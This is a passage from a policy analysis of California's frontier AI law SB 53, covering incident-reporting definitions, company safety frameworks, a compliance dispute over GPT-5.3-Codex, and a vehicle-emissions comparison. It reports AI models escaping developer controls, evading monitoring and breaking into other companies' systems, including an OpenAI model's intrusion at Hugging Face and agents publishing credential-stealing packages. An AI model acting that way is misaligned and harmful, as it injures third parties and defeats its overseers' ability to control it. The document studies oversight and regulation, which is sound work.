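Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that when the law passed, no frontier company had reached the level of danger that would require a report. If Cal OES keeps to its reading of the law, its first yearly summary could plausibly show no critical safety incidents in a year when the governor's office counted dozens of escapes and intrusions by AI models.

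Cal OES may have learned about a model that misbehaved in testing from another source, the confidential summaries of developers' internal risk assessments. But the law does not say how thorough these assessments must be. As LawAI notes, a developer can therefore limit what the agency learns by assessing its internal risks less carefully.

### What a count of zero would mean

A count of injuries can reveal very little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a careful developer has 5 events a year in which a model escapes its controls, a careless developer has 20, and one event in a thousand injures somebody.

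If only injuries are reportable, the careful developer will file no reports in 99.5 percent of years and the careless one will file none in 98 percent, so the state would learn almost nothing about which is which from a year without reports. An official who was 50 percent confident that a developer was the careful one should be only 50.4 percent confident after it goes a year without filing a report.

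Now suppose that near misses count too, and that each developer reports 60 percent of its events. The careful developer will file 3 reports in an average year, and the careless one 12. If events occur independently and at a steady rate (a Poisson model), the difference is easy to see:

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Events per year | 5 | 20 |
| Chance of no reports if only injuries count | 99.5% | 98.0% |
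| Expected reports if near misses count | 3 | 12 |
| Chance of five or fewer reports if near misses count | 91.6% | 2.0% |

A year with five or fewer reports is about 45 times more likely to come from the careful developer. If the same official learned that a developer had filed five or fewer, the official could be about 98 percent confident that it was the careful one.

The example's weak point is its assumption that both developers report the same share of their events. If the careless developer noticed or reported only 15 percent of its 20 events, it would also file 3 reports a year, and the two would again look identical. If the careful developer then reported all 5 of its events, it would look worse than the careless one.

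This is a realistic worry, because a company that loses control of its models may also be bad at watching them. Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's models before OpenAI did. A law that counted near misses would therefore also need to require companies to look for them, and to provide for an outside check on whether they did.

The reporting form would also have to define what counts as one event. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, as 700 misbehaving agents, or as 17,600 hostile actions. The Poisson model assumes that one event doesn't make another more likely, which is wrong if a single flaw releases hundreds of agents at once. Without a definition, a company could halve its total by grouping the same actions differently.

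A lower reporting threshold could also produce too many reports. A model that tries a forbidden command and fails has technically attempted to get around a control, and a busy laboratory might log thousands of such attempts a day. Legislators face a similar choice when they set the quantity of a chemical below which a factory need not report. The aim would be to collect enough near misses to compare developers while keeping the few urgent reports easy for officials to find.

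### Europe's wider definition

The European Union's rules are a useful comparison because they applied to the same company and the same break-in. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face, according to LawAI.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". These are events that directly or indirectly lead to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
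- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list is broader than California's, since serious property damage can count even if it is well below $1 billion. It still might not have covered the break-in. LawAI says "property" here appears to mean physical objects, and the attack didn't damage any.

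The European Commission closed much of that gap through interpretation. Its guidelines also count a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model, giving cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights as examples. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, says much the same. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission enforces these rules and has said it will follow its own interpretation.

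Even so, Europe's reporting system did not work especially well. LawAI reports that OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The company has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The European rules also do not make clear whether near misses count, or whether a developer must report an incident that involves only models it has never put on the European market. In the Hugging Face case, GPT-5.6 Sol's release probably helped bring the event within the rules.

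The European report also concerned an attack that the victim had already made public, so it is weak evidence that the reporting duty would reveal hidden events. The RubyGems case is better evidence, and it suggests that the duty would not reveal them. A broader definition gives officials a firmer right to be told about such events, but if it is vague, developers can still decide that it doesn't cover their own case.

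LawAI suggests protecting companies from penalties when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do. Europe already has a rule that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. California has no such protection, so a developer that is unsure whether an event qualifies has a good reason not to report it.

### The attempts to correct SB 53

The first notable call for a change came from Hugging Face, the victim, whose chief executive said on 3 August that governments should force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

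On 21 August, OpenAI also asked for changes to SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) describes it as the first major AI laboratory to do so. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents, and to require stronger security throughout development. It defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

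Critics noticed that the request suited OpenAI, which supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, said costly monitoring rules could protect large developers from smaller rivals, though he thought they might be necessary anyway. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had followed OpenAI's lobbying, mocked the company's account of its past support but welcomed the proposal. He said policymakers still find it a new idea that a model can be dangerous before release.

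As the legislative session neared its end, the incident definition had not changed. On 18 September, Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* gave California's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to AI safety law. One was a new definition of critical safety incidents that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover those recently reported.

SB 53's yearly review of definitions would not have fixed this problem, although Newsom's spokesperson had defended the law to Mission Local as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Under the enacted text in AGORA, the review concerns only which models and developers the law covers, not which incidents they must report.

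LawAI responded to the order with detailed amendments that would make several kinds of event reportable whether or not they did any harm: theft of unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, a cyberattack by a model acting on its own, and disruption of critical infrastructure. A company can observe these events, so it would not have to judge whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. The amendments would also add near misses, require developers to maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents, and cover any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, regardless of the computing power used to train them. Cal OES could add new categories by regulation and investigate incidents itself.

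The main proposals differ a good deal once nobody has been hurt:

| Event with no injuries | SB 53 now | OpenAI's request | LawAI's proposal | European Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model under test breaks into another company's systems | Only if it also deceives its developer and shows increased catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Probably, if the breach is serious |
| A thief copies unreleased weights | No | No | Yes | Probably |
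| A model gets around its developer's monitoring during internal work | Only if it uses deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Somebody tries and fails to make a biological weapon with a model's help | No | No | Yes, as a near miss | Unclear |

OpenAI's version would have covered its own July incident but little else in the table, so a legislature that copied it would be tailoring its law to that one incident.

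The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's summary, it recommends that the state expand incident reporting, set baseline safety standards, and require independent testing at every stage of a model's development. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap companies' use of AI to build more powerful AI.

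On 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53 as the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act. Mowshowitz (2026), who strongly supports the bill, says in the line-by-line commentary *RTFB* that it would place outside evaluators inside the companies, strengthen enforcement and lower the computing threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25. The lower threshold would reduce doubt about whether the law covers models like the one behind the July attack. The bill also has provisions on critical safety incidents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a co-sponsor, and the Assembly's speaker is a co-author.

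AB 1 is not yet law, so the definition that did not cover the break-in still applies. If the bill is signed in the autumn and takes effect the next January, as SB 53 did, a new definition would apply from January 2028, about a year and a half after the attack.

### A laboratory at work, or a failure that others exposed?

Supporters of state experiments can point out that California found a defect in its law and had a bill to revise the law within five months of the break-in. Few legislatures move that fast, and Congress is usually much slower, as ARI warned when it opposed SB 53 as a national standard. If Congress had copied the law in late 2025 and barred the states from going further, the gap would now exist nationwide and be much harder to close.

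The federal government has handled a similar problem poorly. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, but four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

SB 53 did almost nothing to uncover these incidents. Hugging Face caught the intruders, OpenAI chose to disclose its part, and researchers and reporters found several of the other cases. Texas has no frontier AI law, yet its attorney general knew enough by 3 August to sign a letter telling OpenAI to preserve its records. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion and OpenAI had stayed silent, Cal OES would have had no report, and California officials would have had no reason to revisit the definition.

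Legislators could also have foreseen this defect without an experiment, because a law that requires an injury will miss events that injure no one. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047, the one Newsom vetoed, would have covered the attack. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and no one can test the claim, but people were certainly discussing broader rules before 2026.

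SB 53 did make the failure easier to identify. Because California had a reporting duty, legislators could ask an official whether the break-in met it, and he had to answer in public. They could then identify the wording that kept it from being reportable. In a state without such a law, the same news could have prompted a general demand for action, but it would not have shown which definition fails. Congress does not need to wait for the first Cal OES summary to use this finding about workability, which is that a duty to report AI incidents should not depend on somebody getting hurt.

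The state has published no evidence about the incidents themselves, and its first summary will be hard to interpret even if it is accurate. The episode also provides little evidence about whether the law changes what developers do. OpenAI tightened its testing and slowed some of its work after July, but it was reacting to the attack and the publicity, not to a report it had to file with California.

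Because New York and Illinois share California's main definitions, their reporting duties will start in January 2027 with much the same gap unless they amend their laws too. If only California corrects its definition, companies will face a real difference between the states for the first time, and opponents of state regulation will have a better example of a patchwork. That difference would also make a more informative experiment than the current one. If a developer reported ten events to California under a broad definition and none to New York under the old one, Congress could see which events the injury requirement had excluded.

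## Do the published safety frameworks contain usable evidence?

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish its safety framework, follow it and justify material changes to it, while Cal OES keeps incident reports confidential. Congress could use the published frameworks to learn how the leading companies handle catastrophic risk, and perhaps whether a law made them handle it better. So far, the frameworks are fair evidence of what companies will promise in public but much weaker evidence of what they do.

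### One document or two

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI models and loss of control. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that this is Anthropic's framework for legal purposes, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go beyond the law or differ from it. It also says that much of the new document "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years". If so, much of its content is not an effect of the law.

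OpenAI took longer to do the same, announcing its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, almost five months after the duty to publish began (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI describes the document as both its framework under California's law and the public summary of the one it owes the European Union. Before May, outsiders held the company to its older Preparedness Framework, which continues alongside the new one.

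This split affects what the state can enforce, because SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its legal framework. On its transparency page, Anthropic (2026) promises to publish Risk Reports every three to six months and to have independent outsiders review them. The reports are to explain whether Anthropic should continue developing and deploying its models. The rules for the reviews are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary document. Unless the legal framework repeats those rules, Anthropic could probably drop the reviews without violating it.

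Google has kept a single document, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and released version 3.1 on 17 April. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member at the research group GovAI, welcomes the decision to keep one document and argues that Anthropic and OpenAI did not need separate compliance documents.

Meta replaced its earlier policy with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework on 8 April. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the new version adds a section on loss of control and commits Meta to reporting on its evaluations and the reasons for its deployment decisions. xAI has published two versions of its framework since California's SB 53 passed. In the first, dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) states that the framework complies with SB 53. In the second, which took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026)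 no longer mentions the law.

| Company | Current framework | Separate voluntary policy | Presented as a response to California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, first published December 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Preparedness Framework | Yes |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | None | No |
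| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 | None announced | Not in the announcement |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 2026 | None | Only in the December 2025 version |

### What officials can compare

An official with all five documents could quickly check which dangers each company addresses. All five cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI also list large-scale manipulation, which the European code of practice covers and SB 53 does not. xAI says it took the term from the code. At least some of what these companies published in 2026 therefore reflects European rules more than California's.

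Comparing the danger of different companies' models is much harder, because each company defines its own danger levels. OpenAI has three tiers for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the second if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, in making a known threat. Google's critical level, as the GovAI review describes it, concerns help that lets people with low to medium resources pose a material risk of an attack. If OpenAI put a model in its second tier and Google put one just below its critical level, readers could not tell from the frameworks alone which model was more dangerous.

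Google's standard can also change without a revision to the framework. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, so a competitor's release could lead Google to accept more risk. The framework's one paragraph on internal governance is vague about who makes these decisions and doesn't identify anyone with the power to stop a release.

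xAI's December framework was the easiest to test. xAI said it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The second limit is very weak, since a model could lie in 49 of 100 cases and pass. But at least outsiders could see that it was weak.

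Even a number is hard to use without knowing how the company tested the model. Suppose a model's true rate of answering restricted questions is 8 percent. It would meet xAI's limit by luck about 9 percent of the time on a test of 100 questions, but almost never on a test of 1,000. A regulator would need to know the number of questions, how the company chose them, and how many times it ran the test before reporting a result.

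The June version contains neither limit. xAI now promises to apply acceptance criteria with a margin of security but does not state the criteria. Two consecutive sentences in its passage on risk acceptance match OpenAI's May framework word for word, including a promise to review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". A reviewer using a checklist of topics would credit both companies for that promise, although only OpenAI's document sets out such tiers.

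### How specific the frameworks were before the law

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline from just before SB 53 took effect. The researchers, at the research non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they recorded a score, the supporting quotations and their reasoning.

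Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. No company reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many promises were also discretionary, using phrases such as "may consider" even for decisions as important as pausing development.

A strict rubric could produce low scores for almost anyone, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a young industry may naturally do badly against standards from much older ones. But they also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore involved practices that a competitor had already put in writing.

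The scores measure only the documents, so a careless company with a detailed framework would outscore a careful one with a vague framework. This is less of a drawback for SB 53, because the state can hold a company only to what it has written. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks worked better for companies' own planning than for helping outsiders hold companies to account.

### What companies leave out when they revise

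SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. That safeguard works only if readers can tell what changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often readers can identify the changes.

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 instances of commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it or how strongly it bound the company. Zhu then asked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

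Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account of the changes from the company. Of the 392 material changes in those pairs, 36 percent were clear from the account. For another 34 percent, the company mentioned the general kind of commitment but did not say what had changed, and for 30 percent it gave no indication of a change. Zhu calls the combined share of the last two groups, 64 percent, the strict silent revision rate.

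Across all twelve pairs, 75 percent of the changes to the frameworks' existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. In their accounts of the changes, companies failed to identify 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings, by the strict measure.

Some of the changes to these frameworks are important. Google's framework once defined a critical level of AI-driven research partly by a doubling of progress from 2020–2024 rates. Google has since replaced that criterion with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", while announcing that it had sharpened its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to continue to enable outside research and government access. The next version of its framework kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI's list of twelve changes did not mention this.

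Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it believed the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning safety commitments. Yet when Anthropic made its largest revision to the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, its account of the revision did not identify 27 of the 86 material changes at all, according to Zhu. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one.

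**Did the duty to justify changes help?** The strict rate was 60 percent in the three pairs completed before 2026 and 67 percent in the five completed afterward. The comparison is legally flawed because the later group includes a voluntary policy that Anthropic does not treat as its framework under SB 53, as well as Naver, a South Korean company. Without those two, the later rate is 66 percent, with 85 silent changes out of 129 across Google, Meta and Microsoft.

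Only two companies made revisions both before and after the date. Anthropic's rate rose from 56 to 67 percent, and Google's fell from 75 to 48 percent. There are too few revisions to tell whether the law made any difference, though it clearly didn't solve the problem.

Zhu relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models to classify the changes, although Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. No other person coded the changes independently. In one check, two other Claude models agreed only moderately with the final classifications of what companies had announced. However, their strict rates on the same sample were 52 and 55 percent, close to the 58 percent in the study's own coding, so the broad finding is more reliable than the exact percentage.

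A silent change is also visible to anyone who compares the two texts. A state office could do this easily, but the two texts are not always both available. Anthropic has published four versions of its compliance framework but withdrawn the first three, so readers can see its list of changes but cannot check it. Zhu also found nine cases in which companies replaced a file without changing its address or version label. Requiring companies to keep every version online would cost very little.

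xAI gave no account of any of its revisions. Zhu counted 44 material changes between its December and June frameworks, of which 24 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. If xAI is a large frontier developer, as its December framework implies, SB 53 required it to publish a justification. An official could check whether it did so without seeing a single internal file.

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction. A company can justify a revision in general terms, for example by saying that it made the framework more flexible, and still leave readers unsure which promises it dropped.

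### Did the scores move after the law began?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives some indication of whether the frameworks contain usable evidence. For the summer edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The institute also reported whether each overall grade had changed since the winter 2025 edition, the last before SB 53 took effect.

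| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks only, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |

Among the five American companies, one grade rose, two fell and two stayed the same. Among the three Chinese companies, which are a very rough comparison group, two grades fell and one stayed the same. The grades show no general improvement among American companies after January 2026, and the difference between the two groups is far too small to support any conclusion.

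The overall grade is also a poor measure of SB 53, since it covers watermarking, privacy and other matters that the law does not address. Between editions, the institute added indicators for military use and major safety incidents, which could lower a company's grade even if its framework improved. It also gave the experts summaries of the new state laws, which may have raised their expectations. European deadlines were approaching at the same time, so any improvement could have been a response to those instead.

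The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks, but the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision-making authority. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, and its evidence on frameworks draws on SaferAI's criteria, so its agreement with Stelling and colleagues is not independent confirmation.

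### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards the framework required.

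These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project interprets OpenAI's framework as requiring them before the release of any model that reaches the high category for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that they are necessary only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it published with the model.

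OpenAI's defense therefore depended on the model lacking that autonomy. OpenAI said proxy tests and its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, supported this conclusion, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the rule did not look ambiguous to him from the relevant documents.

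The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state laws, including those on AI safety, but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public ruling on the accusation appears to have been made since then. The office's lawsuit against OpenAI in November concerned cybersecurity incidents.

The public record cannot settle the case. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI needed the safeguards whether or not the model was autonomous, and the main question is whether it had them in place. If OpenAI's reading is correct, somebody has to judge whether its proxy tests were good enough, and the company holds most of the evidence. An investigator could seek earlier drafts of the framework and the Safety Advisory Group's notes, which could help answer both questions but are not among the published documents.

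The dispute did provide useful evidence about workability, since The Midas Project could make a specific accusation because OpenAI had published a specific trigger, and OpenAI had to defend its interpretation in public. A similar complaint would be harder to make under the Frontier Governance Framework, whose section on safety measures does not tie any particular safeguard to a risk tier. In that section, OpenAI says only that it will use appropriate measures and won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

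### What a self-written standard can teach

Compliance with SB 53 is a bad measure of safety because the law binds companies to promises they choose themselves. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a very low floor because a company picks its own plan, can change it when it needs to, and only has to follow it and be honest about it.

Suppose company A promises to run 40 safety tests before a release and runs 36, while company B promises five and runs all five. Company A has run about seven times as many tests, but it has broken four promises and could face up to $4 million in penalties if each counts as a violation. A table of violations would rank the two companies in the wrong order, and company A's lawyers would advise it to promise less next time.

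There is some evidence that companies want to keep their legal promises narrow. Anthropic and OpenAI both separated their legal documents from more ambitious voluntary ones, and xAI removed its numerical limits. Other explanations are possible. Anthropic and OpenAI say they want their own policies to be able to go further than the law, and xAI may have rewritten its framework to fit the European code. Zhu's figures also don't support the idea that SB 53 sped up the retreat. Across all twelve pairs, weakenings, removals and relocations together made up 78 percent of material changes to existing commitments before 2026 and 72 percent afterward.

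Without verifying what companies publish, officials can learn which subjects companies are willing to address, how long they take to publish, and which words cause disputes. They can also see when a company withdraws a promise, if they have the old text. They cannot learn whether a company ran its tests properly or whether a safeguard worked. Agencies that collect factories' own figures on chemical releases also can't tell whether the figures are accurate without checking them, though a quantity of a chemical is easier to define than an acceptable risk.

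### The summaries of internal risk

The published frameworks contain little about what companies do with unreleased models. OpenAI applies its legal framework to internal use only "in some cases", for risks from models that get around oversight. Google DeepMind requires an assessment of remaining risk for some powerful models if employees use them in high-risk ways, such as building the company's security systems or automating AI research.

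Cal OES should learn more from the confidential summaries that large developers must send it, though a few reassuring sentences could be enough to comply. The summaries are due every quarter unless a company tells the agency in writing that it prefers another schedule, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

July's break-in at Hugging Face shows why these summaries could matter. An unreleased OpenAI model was mainly responsible, and the company had noticed irregular activity in May. A good summary for April to June could have told Cal OES about that activity at around the time the attack began. To be useful, each one should cover at least the following:

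- which unreleased models the company uses, for what work and since when;
- what those models can reach, especially the internet, security systems and model weights;
- how much of their activity the company monitors, and how often the monitoring catches deliberate test cases;
- each confirmed case in which a model got around a control, even if it did no harm;
- whether the company assessed the risk before or after it gave its staff wide access.

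The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI make such assessments before wide internal use. Companies could also report how much of their code AI writes, which xAI listed in December as something it might publish.

Readers need the monitoring figures to interpret the number of incidents. If a company monitors 60 percent of its models' activity and catches 80 percent of the misbehavior there, it will catch 48 percent of all cases, assuming that the models misbehave equally often when unmonitored. Twelve recorded cases would then suggest about 25 in total. The assumption of equal rates is probably optimistic for a model that can tell when it is being monitored.

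Much of this information would help attackers, which is a good reason to keep it from the public but a weaker reason to keep it from Congress. Cal OES could publish how many summaries it received, how many covered each topic, and how many it returned with questions, without identifying any company. Officials could also check Anthropic's public Risk Reports against what the company tells the state over the same months.

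### What SB 813 and AB 1405 could add

Two California laws could bring in outsiders to test companies' claims. SB 813 sets up the voluntary system of verification by state-approved bodies, and AB 1405 requires auditors of AI systems to register with the state. Neither requires frontier developers to undergo audits, but Illinois's law will.

Verification under SB 813 could be most useful in a case like GPT-5.3-Codex. An approved body with access to OpenAI's records could check whether the proxy tests supported the claim about autonomy and whether the safeguards were in place. It could also read earlier drafts to see what the company meant by the disputed rule. The attorney general could still disagree, but would no longer have to choose between a company's account and a critic's reading of a public document.

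Because the system is voluntary, careful companies may be the ones that join, and their results would make the industry look better than it is. But a refusal could become informative if most large developers passed a check, because customers and insurers would then have reason to ask why one declined. That depends on somebody caring about the result, and on companies being unable to choose a lenient reviewer.

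AB 1405's register should help officials see who the auditors are, how many there are, and whether a few firms audit the whole industry. Registration alone is weak evidence that an auditor can evaluate a frontier model. The register also won't start until 2029, a year after Illinois's first mandatory audits.

Some developers accept outside checks in principle. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes yearly audits of frontier developers' procedures by established audit organizations, with the reports going to a new body it calls a FARO. Later audits could test compliance with standards the FARO had identified. Starting with procedures makes sense while nobody agrees on the right safety standards, but the first audits would still measure each company against its own procedures.

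Auditors who check a company only against its current framework cannot find a breach of a promise to do whatever is "appropriate", and, as Zhu points out, they will treat every unannounced change as part of the new baseline. SB 813's criteria, due by May 2027, could address this by having reviewers start with the previous version, mark every commitment that has changed, and report how the company tested each remaining numerical claim.

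## Vehicle emissions: how California's standards became national ones

For decades, federal regulators took vehicle emissions standards, test results and cost figures from California. Emissions are a favorable case for showing how the nation can learn from a state, because a regulator can check a carmaker's claim by running the car on a test stand and measuring the pollutants in grams per mile. Nobody can yet check a claim about catastrophic AI risk that way. The federal regulators were also working under a statute that made specific allowance for California's experiments, and frontier AI has no such statute.

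### Two standards instead of fifty

California began regulating vehicle pollution in 1957. In 1966 it became the first government in the world to limit tailpipe emissions from new cars, according to the consultancy MJBA (2018). Congress had authorized federal limits only the year before. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) quotes testimony from that time in which a federal health official warned that if Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania each wrote their own rules, a carmaker trying to design engines for all of them "would go out of [its] mind."

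By 1967 several states were preparing standards, and carmakers asked for a single national one. Congress agreed and barred states from setting emission standards for new vehicles, but California's delegation won an exception. The exception covers any state that had adopted vehicle standards, other than for crankcase emissions, before 30 March 1966. California was the only state that had, though the statute does not name it.

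Supporters defended the exception as an experiment. Senator George Murphy of California said the state would be "a testing agent for various types of controls" and that the whole country would benefit from the research. In September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted that remark in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* and cited Brandeis's dissent on state laboratories.

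The exception works through a waiver, which is federal permission to enforce a state standard that federal law would otherwise override. Section 209 of the Clean Air Act sets out the procedure:

1. California adopts a standard and determines that its standards, taken together, protect public health and welfare at least as well as the federal ones.
2. It applies to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which invites comments and offers a public hearing.
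3. EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds that California's determination was arbitrary and capricious, that the state doesn't need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards conflict with another part of the act. EPA reads this last ground as a question about whether carmakers have the technology and enough time to comply at a reasonable cost.

Opponents of a waiver have the burden of proof. EPA has granted California more than 100 waivers and refused one in full only once.

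In 1977, Congress added section 177 to the Clean Air Act, which lets other states with federally approved air-quality plans adopt California's standards without EPA's permission. Their standards must be identical to California's, and both California and the adopting state must adopt them at least two years before the model year begins. A 1990 amendment bars these states from doing anything that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle" different from both the California car and the federal one.

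Because of the identity rule, a carmaker faces two standards no matter how many states copy California. By May 2025, seventeen states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. The California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution agency, estimated that the states following its rules accounted for about 40 percent of new car and light-truck registrations.

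Even identical state rules can multiply the work of complying. When California began asking carmakers for small numbers of fuel-cell cars, each state that copied the program could have demanded its own supply. The National Research Council describes the solution, which was to let a fuel-cell car in any participating state count toward the quotas of the others.

### The low-emission vehicle program

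Federal regulators largely borrowed their first emission standards from California. There is a fuller record of what they later learned from the low-emission vehicle program, which the Air Resources Board approved in 1990.

The program limited the average emissions of the cars a company sold in California. For smog-forming organic gases, the limit fell from 0.250 grams per mile in model year 1994 to 0.062 in 2003, a cut of three quarters. A company could sell some dirtier cars if it sold enough cleaner ones. If half its cars emitted 0.08 grams per mile and half 0.04, its average of 0.06 would just meet the 2003 limit.

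Carmakers said they could not meet the standards in time. The Air Resources Board thought they could by installing electrically heated catalysts. A catalytic converter does little until it is hot, and a car emits most of its remaining pollution just after a cold start. Carmakers instead met the standards by developing catalysts that could survive closer to the engine, where they warmed up faster. This made the cars simpler and cheaper than the board had expected.

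In 1990 the board forecast an average added cost of $170 per car, compared with a car that met the federal standard of the time. In 1994 an industry estimate put the added cost at $788. The board's calculation from actual production in 1996 was $120. That figure calls for some caution because the board was evaluating its own forecast, but the board also reported that changes to a Ford Crown Victoria cost $152, more than the $139 it had expected.

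These results reached the rest of the country through bargaining as well as persuasion. In 1991, northeastern states trying to reduce their smog pledged to adopt California's program, and Massachusetts, New York and Maine soon did. Carmakers then offered to sell cleaner cars in all the other states if the northeastern states gave up California's program, especially its requirement to sell electric cars. After more than four years of talks, EPA completed the National Low Emission Vehicle program in 1998. Cars meeting its standards were due in the Northeast in 1999 and in every state except California by 2001. Four states refused the deal and kept California's rules.

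EPA could not simply have ordered the change, because Congress had ruled out new federal standards for cars before model year 2004. For that year, EPA had to decide whether tighter limits, known as Tier 2, were necessary, feasible and worth their cost. It drew on several kinds of evidence:

- Certification records showed that 48 of about 400 engine types in model year 1999 already included a version below the proposed average of 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile.
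- California's engineers had fitted advanced catalysts to five ordinary cars, and all five met the limits the state was then proposing.
- In outside tests, seven of 20 vehicles with heavily aged catalysts met the Tier 2 limits once they ran on low-sulfur fuel, which California had introduced in the 1990s.

California's evidence was weakest for large vehicles. Its two test SUVs exceeded the proposed limits in many runs, and it tested no trucks between 6,000 and 8,500 pounds. Because EPA had its own laboratory, it could identify this gap and fill it by modifying and testing two heavier trucks, both of which passed.

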